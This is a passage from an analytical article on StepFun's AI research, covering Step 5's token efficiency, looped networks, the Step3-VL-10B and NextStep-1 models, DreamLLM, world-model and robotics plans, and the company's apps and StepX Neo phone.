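In another test, 爱范儿's reviewers had Step 5 draw a pelican riding a bicycle at each of its four reasoning settings. The lowest took 22 seconds and 2,019 output tokens, and the highest took 90 seconds and 8,493. The reviewers thought the lowest setting was good enough for many simple jobs. The network was presumably just as deep each time, but the length of its output varied by a factor of four. This is further evidence that the length of a model's reasoning depends a great deal on what its developers have trained and told it to do.

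StepFun's Zhu Yibo gives the architecture more credit. The day after the launch, he wrote that token efficiency had been a top priority for Step 5, and according to 爱范儿, he attributed the gains to some counterintuitive design choices as well as to post-training. Both men could be right, since depth may have made it easier to train the model to be brief, but Zhang's account is more convincing for now because he claims less.

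A proper test would compare a wide network with a deep one, using the same data, post-training and amount of computation. If the deep one reached the same scores with shorter chains of thought, depth would be the likely cause. This would be expensive at the size of Step 5, but researchers could start with much smaller models.

A plausible reason extra layers might go to waste is that residual connections let a layer leave its input almost unchanged. The usual training method doesn't require each layer to do a share of the reasoning, so training can easily settle on a solution in which many layers contribute very little.

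### Loops with intermediate supervision

If he were designing the next model, Zhang said, he might consider a loop combined with intermediate supervision. A looped network runs the same layers several times before it produces a token. If F stands for the whole stack of layers and h₀ is the starting state, then

h₁ = F(h₀), h₂ = F(h₁), h₃ = F(h₂), and so on.

Looping makes the network effectively deeper without adding weights. Google researchers had already used the idea in 2018, in a design called the Universal Transformer. Looping also addresses part of the complaint about one-way flow, because the last layer's output returns to the first layer as a full list of numbers instead of a single token.

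A loop can go to waste just as extra layers can, which is why Zhang wants to change the training too. In ordinary end-to-end training, only the final output is compared with the right answer. Zhang proposed increasing the depth of computation gradually during training and adding signals along the way, so that the model really uses the extra steps. If Eₖ is the error after loop k, one simple version would replace the single final error with a weighted sum:

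total error = w₁E₁ + w₂E₂ + … + wₖEₖ

For the problem (17 × 6) + (45 − 9), the targets for three loops could be 102, then 36, then 138. End-to-end training would use only 138 as a target, leaving the network to learn the intermediate steps without targets.

The hard part is finding the targets, because most legal arguments and software designs lack the obvious intermediate results that arithmetic has. Developers could take targets from the chains of thought that existing models write, but the network might then learn to copy those steps instead of finding better ones. Too much supervision would remove some of the freedom that makes internal reasoning attractive.

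An illustrative calculation shows what a loop would change. Suppose a model has 60 layers and writes 100 reasoning tokens. It performs

60 × 100 = 6,000 successive layer steps.

Now suppose that it runs the same layers four times for each token but writes only 25 tokens:

60 × 4 × 25 = 6,000.

Both versions run the same stack of layers 100 times, but they don't necessarily have the same ability. The looped version carries a richer state from one pass to the next, because it turns that state into a token only after every fourth pass. The version that writes more can draw on 100 tokens instead of 25, which helps when a task involves keeping track of many separate facts or returning to an abandoned idea. It can also be trained on the enormous amount of text in which people explain their reasoning, while no such record exists for the inside of a loop. In either version, a step adds little unless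 training has taught the network to use it.

The example also shows that token efficiency can be a misleading measure. The looped model writes 75% fewer reasoning tokens but does about the same amount of computation in its layers, so it would look four times as efficient by token count while costing nearly as much to run. Step 5's savings over its preview are probably more genuine, since the two versions do about the same amount of computation per token, and the timed tests support this. A fair comparison for a looped model would use total computation, time or price.

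Hidden reasoning is also harder to oversee. People can read a chain of thought to find out where a model went wrong, or whether it is doing something it shouldn't. A written chain is not always a faithful record, but an overseer has less to examine in 25 tokens than in 100.

### Is code enough?

Zhang's other doubt is about what models reason with, since he expects there to be a better representation of the physical world than code.

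Code works very well for some physical things. The reviewer for 钛媒体 asked Step 5 for an animated V8 engine, and the model used the real equation for a piston driven by a crank instead of a simple wave. If the crank has radius r, the connecting rod has length l and the crank has turned through an angle θ, the piston's distance from the centre of the crank is

r cos θ + √(l² − r² sin² θ)

With r = 1 and l = 3, the exact equation puts the piston at about 2.83 after a quarter turn, while a simple wave would put it at 3.

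Folding a wet shirt has no such equation. A programmer could simulate the cloth, but would need to know its stiffness, its weight and how it sticks to itself, and a camera can't measure most of that. People fold shirts without knowing any of it, which is the best reason to think Zhang may be right. An obvious candidate for the better representation is the internal state of a world model, learned from video and the results of actions.

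Small errors add up in a learned representation. If each predicted step has a 99% chance of being right, and the errors are independent, a 100-step sequence has only a 37% chance of being right throughout. A program that uses the correct equation doesn't accumulate errors this way, so a good system may well need both.

Researchers in China disagree about this too. 智东西's *WAIC五位首席科学家交锋* (2026) describes a July panel that included Zhang, on whether AI should centre on language or on the world. Qiu Xipeng of Fudan University argued that intelligence still depends on language, and that the main job is to align other kinds of data with it. Qiu thought that models lack a grasp of complicated real situations as well as extra senses. Zhao Deli, chief scientist of Alibaba's DAMO Academy, expected multimodal models to be the next paradigm, and argued that a model can learn intelligence from video because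 video records what people do. Zhang's remarks in December are closer to Zhao's position, although Zhang was talking about code rather than language in general.

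## How far has StepFun got along its own route?

StepFun has reached the multimodal stage, with models for text, images, video and sound. It has explored unified understanding and generation in research models, but as far as its announcements show, none of its flagship models both interprets and generates images. Its public work on world models still consists mostly of plans.

The company didn't finish one stage before starting the next. According to 虎嗅网, Jiang launched Step-1, a language model, and Step-1V, a multimodal one, on the same day in March 2024. StepFun has since released many specialised models. The Step Audio 3 series of September 2026 has five, for live conversation, speech recognition, voice generation and music, according to 第一财经's *阶跃星辰发布Step Audio 3系列模型* (2026).

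It is hard to tell how much of this work is Zhang's. *StepAudio 3 Gen Technical Report* (Lin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists 71 contributors in alphabetical order, including Zhang and Jiang. The papers on StepFun's image models Step3-VL-10B and NextStep-1 list Zhang as a "sponsor", which suggests oversight more than daily research.

### Understanding images: Step3-VL-10B

In January 2026, StepFun released Step3-VL-10B, a model with about ten billion parameters that takes in images and text but outputs only text. *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (Huang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) explains how the model was built.

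An image passes through a vision encoder, a network of 1.8 billion parameters that cuts the picture into small patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. A projector then merges neighbouring patches, reducing their number to a sixteenth, and converts them into the form that the language model uses for words. If each patch is 14 pixels wide, the usual size for this encoder, a view of 728 × 728 pixels gives 52 × 52 = 2,704 patches, which the projector reduces to 169 image tokens. The model also receives closer crops of 504 × 504 pixels, at 81 tokens each, which help it read small print. The language model predicts the answer from a single sequence containing all these tokens and the user's question.

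That language model began as Qwen3-8B, which Alibaba had already trained, and the vision encoder came from outside StepFun too. So Step3-VL-10B isn't "native" in the strict sense of learning from several kinds of data from the start. StepFun then trained all the parts together on 1.2 trillion tokens of text and images. The data included about 400 million examples of locating or counting objects, 80 million full-page documents and 23 million examples of phone and computer screens.

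StepFun next taught the model to reason from worked answers. The team at first used nine text examples for every multimodal one, and later used equal amounts. It then trained the model with reinforcement learning for 1,400 rounds, keeping the vision encoder fixed. The model thus learned to reason largely through language, and then applied that reasoning to pictures.

The team also compared two smaller encoders, one trained on images alone and one already aligned with language. The aligned encoder scored 70.1 on a test of reading text in images, compared with 57.6 for the other. The difference was small on most other tests. Huang and colleagues concluded that aligning vision with language is still necessary for training such models efficiently. This fits Qiu Xipeng's view that other kinds of data should be aligned with language.

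The model gets its best scores with a method called parallel coordinated reasoning, in which it answers a question 16 times, then reads all 16 answers and writes a final one. The table compares its scores from the usual single attempt and from the parallel method with those of much larger models.

| Test | Step3-VL, single | Step3-VL, parallel | GLM-4.6V (106B) | Qwen3-VL (235B) | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
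|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU (university questions with images) | 78.1 | 80.1 | 75.2 | 78.7 | 83.9 |
| AIME 2025 (text-only maths contest) | 87.7 | 94.4 | 71.9 | 83.6 | 84.0 |
| SimpleVQA (facts about images) | 53.1 | 54.6 | 58.0 | 59.3 | 66.9 |
| CountBench (counting objects) | 88.8 | 88.8 | 92.1 | 92.5 | 87.8 |
| All-Angles-Bench (one scene from several viewpoints) | 57.2 | 64.7 | 62.9 | 60.6 | 65.9 |
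| ERQA (reasoning for robots) | 48.9 | 51.8 | 47.8 | 53.5 | 62.3 |

These results are impressive for a model this small. But its clearest win is in a maths contest with no pictures, and it trails Gemini by more than ten points on the robot questions. The parallel method also runs the model 17 times, which cancels part of the saving from its small size. Huang and colleagues named Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 as the frontier at the time, yet compared their model with the older Gemini 2.5 Pro.

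They also say the model avoids the usual trade-off between text and vision. Its text results do beat those of most other vision-language models of similar size. They don't report the more direct comparison, with a text-only model given the same further training.

During reinforcement learning, the model's answers to reasoning problems grew longer as it improved, while its answers to simple visual tasks grew shorter. The team hypothesizes that people rarely write down how they look at a picture, such as glancing at the whole and then checking a detail, so the model has few examples of this process to learn from. The parallel method partly makes up for this by producing several guesses to compare. Eventually the team wants to train the model to reach the same answer without writing out the comparisons, which is close to Zhang's aim of moving reasoning inside the network.

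### One model for seeing and drawing

Zhang worked on unified models before StepFun had released anything. While at Megvii, he was a project leader on *DreamLLM* (Dong, Han and colleagues, 2023), first posted that September. Eight of its fourteen authors, including Zhang, also appear on the Step3-VL-10B author list, so much of the team seems to have moved to StepFun with him.

DreamLLM attached an existing image generator, Stable Diffusion, to a language model. While writing, the language model can produce a special token where a picture should go. The model then receives 64 learned inputs, called dream queries, and its outputs summarise what the picture should contain. Stable Diffusion uses this summary to turn random noise into an image, which goes back into the language model so that later text can refer to it.

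To train the system, Dong and colleagues added noise to a real picture and had Stable Diffusion predict that noise. If ε is the true noise, z the noisy picture in compressed form and C the summary from the language model, the error is

‖ε − ε̂(z, C)‖²

where ε̂ is the prediction. Stable Diffusion's own weights stayed fixed, so training could reduce the error only by improving C. The language model therefore had to learn which details matter for drawing a scene.

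Dong and colleagues also tested whether the two skills help each other by training versions of the model on the same data with different goals. The last column shows FID, which measures how much the statistics of generated pictures differ from those of real ones, so lower is better.

| Training goal | MM-Vet | VQAv2 | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation only | – | – | 8.57 |
| Understanding only | 34.4 | 54.3 | – |
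| Both | 35.9 | 56.6 | 8.46 |

Learning to draw did seem to improve understanding, but only slightly. MM-Vet has 218 questions, so a gain of 1.5 points is about three questions. The 2.3-point gain on VQAv2, a much larger test, is better evidence. Training the model on understanding as well barely improved its images, although this is the benefit Jiang later emphasised. The language model itself improved them far more, since Stable Diffusion alone had an FID of 12.43.

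StepFun's own attempt, *NextStep-1* (2025), moved image generation into the language model. It is built on Qwen2.5-14B, another Alibaba model, and treats a picture as a sequence of tokens to predict one after another, like words. A compressor turns a 256 × 256 pixel picture into a 32 × 32 grid with 16 numbers in each cell. Merging each 2 × 2 block of cells then gives a 16 × 16 grid, or 256 tokens of 64 numbers each.

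Text tokens come from a fixed vocabulary, but these image tokens can take any values. NextStep-1 therefore adds a small network of 157 million parameters, which starts from random numbers and moves them step by step towards a plausible patch. For example, if a number starts at 0.2 and its value in the real patch is 1.0, the network learns to predict a change of +0.8. The main model's output guides this network, and each finished patch influences the next.

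The team replaced this small network with versions of 40 million and 528 million parameters, and the results hardly changed. This suggests that the language model largely determines what the picture shows. In DreamLLM, a separate generator still made the whole picture.

NextStep-1 scored 0.417 on OneIG-Bench, a broad test of image generation, which is higher than the 0.311 of Emu3, the Beijing academy's unified model, but lower than the 0.539 of Alibaba's specialised Qwen-Image. On one image-editing test it scored 6.58, while StepFun's dedicated editor, Step1X-Edit, scored 6.97. NextStep-1 is also slow because it produces image patches one at a time, and the team found it hard to train at high resolution.

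The best support for Jiang's argument comes from another experiment, in which NextStep-1 wrote out its reasoning about what the picture should show before generating it. This raised its score on WISE, which tests whether pictures reflect knowledge of the world, from 0.54 to 0.67. So reasoning in language can make images more accurate. The team didn't report any tests of image understanding, so it's unclear whether learning to generate images improved the model's ability to understand them.

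Later work outside StepFun is more encouraging on that point. *SenseNova-U1* (2026), on a unified model from the Chinese company SenseTime, covers tests where generating images can help, such as jigsaws, mazes, sliding puzzles and geometry problems. It concludes that generation meaningfully supports reasoning. Drawing obviously helps with a maze, though, and may help much less with ordinary questions about a photograph.

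StepFun has yet to bring this research into its main product line. It says Step 5 Preview takes in text and images, but doesn't mention image output. Its July 2026 family of small models for phones and cars also divides the work between a base model and separate products for audio, screen control and generation, according to IT之家's *阶跃星辰端侧模型全家桶 Step Edge 登场，面向手机、汽车等终端场景* (2026). Separate models can make sense on a phone, where memory is limited, but their continued use in a flagship suggests that StepFun hasn't yet found unification worthwhile.

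### World models and robots

The Step3-VL-10B paper ends with a plan for world models. The team wants to train on large amounts of video together with records of what robots sense and do, and to check the model's answers with physics simulations. A simulator can show whether a stack of boxes falls over, so no one has to label the result. The team also wants the model to predict, before it acts, how a scene will change, which is why an agent needs a world model.

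StepFun's robotics recruitment in December 2026 is aimed at some of this work. Tech星球's *阶跃星辰开辟具身新战场，AI五小龙仅剩智谱* (2026) reports that the base-model team wanted specialists in robotics, mechanical and electrical engineering, and computer-aided design, partly to create objects for robots to handle in simulation. The post was open to full-time staff, interns and outside advisers. StepFun has also joined Alibaba, Zhipu and others in investing in 原力灵机, which makes models for robots.

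These are signs of intent, and StepFun may be reacting to competitors as much as following Jiang's plan. In the job advertisement, StepFun asks candidates to work out how OpenAI's Astra and Anthropic's Fable acquired their abilities, and to study where they fail at engineering and robot tasks. Tech星球 reports that Astra succeeded at 95% of simple pick-and-place tasks without any robot training. Fable 5.2 completed 64.9% of tasks in a simulated test with two robot arms, more than most models built specially for robots. An unnamed investor told the outlet that Chinese model companies were turning to robotics because they lacked the computing power to train a model like Astra.

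StepFun also lost people whose experience would have been useful for building a world model. Duan Nan, who first led its video-generation work, left in June 2025 with some of the core video team, according to 虎嗅网. Video generators are a natural starting point for world models because they learn how scenes change over time. 虎嗅网 also reports that outsiders worried about whether StepFun had the resources to complete its route.

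### Chatbots, agents and phones

StepFun's first detour was into consumer apps. In March 2024 it launched Yuewen (跃问), a general assistant, and Maopaoya (冒泡鸭), a role-playing chatbot. The product team believed in a "data flywheel", in which the apps would attract users, their conversations would improve the models, and better models would attract more users. Jiang said StepFun was spending several million yuan a month on advertising for each product.

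Maopaoya attracted few users. In December 2024 it had far fewer than the rival companion apps Xingye and Maoxiang, which had about 6.6 million and 5.4 million monthly users in China. StepFun stopped most of its advertising that month and merged the Maopaoya team into Yuewen. The team also found that entertaining chats did little to improve the model's general abilities. StepFun closed Maopaoya in September 2025. Yuewen, by then renamed 阶跃AI, had only about 506,000 monthly app users in June 2026.

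The turn to agents fits the route better. In December 2025 StepFun released Step-GUI, a series of agents that operate apps by looking at the screen. DoNews reported that the agents worked with more than 200 apps. StepFun also trained Step3-VL-10B on over two million recorded sequences of actions such as clicking, sliding and typing. Both projects use visual understanding directly. Step 5's focus on programming has less to do with the order of modalities, although a robot that runs on code would benefit from it.

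Phones were already the most successful outlet for StepFun's models. The company says that by early 2026 its models were in more than 42 million phones from brands including OPPO, Honor and ZTE. StepFun then decided, under Yin Qi, to make its own phone. *China's StepFun beats Apple and OpenAI to 'world's first AI phone'* (Chang, 2026) describes the StepX Neo, unveiled in July with an operating system designed for agents. Its assistant, Amoo, can work across services such as Alipay, Didi and Meituan. The phone went on sale in October for 3,999 yuan.

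The case for making phones is partly financial. Training large models is expensive, and StepFun needs a business that can keep paying for it, especially now that it has suspended its Hong Kong listing. StepFun can reach many people by supplying other brands, but those manufacturers help decide which apps the model can use. On its own phone, StepFun can design the model, operating system and hardware together. It can also learn where agents fail at real tasks, which would be more useful for training than role-playing chats.

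StepFun now has to pay for designing, selling and repairing phones while it trains its next model. Its consumer apps struggled to attract users even when they were free to try. A phone agent also learns mostly about screens. It can learn what happens after a tap on "pay", but little about how a wet shirt folds or how hard to grip a glass.

StepFun may try to limit the conflict by separating the two businesses. TechNode's *StepFun Reportedly Separates Its Model and Agent-Device Businesses* (2026) says that the phones are moving to a new company while the original one keeps the models, though StepFun hadn't confirmed this. The plan reportedly includes selling both abroad and using the phones as a direct channel for the models. A separate phone company could raise its own money and protect the research budget, but the split might make the phone and the model harder to design together.

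So far, supplying models to other manufacturers looks like the safer way to support the research, because StepFun gets wide distribution without the cost of making hardware. Its own phone will probably divide the company's attention and money unless it sells well. After Yin became chairman, investors put in more than five billion yuan and then nearly $2.5 billion, so the device strategy may already have helped to pay for research. But whether the phone itself can fund research depends on its sales and profit margin.
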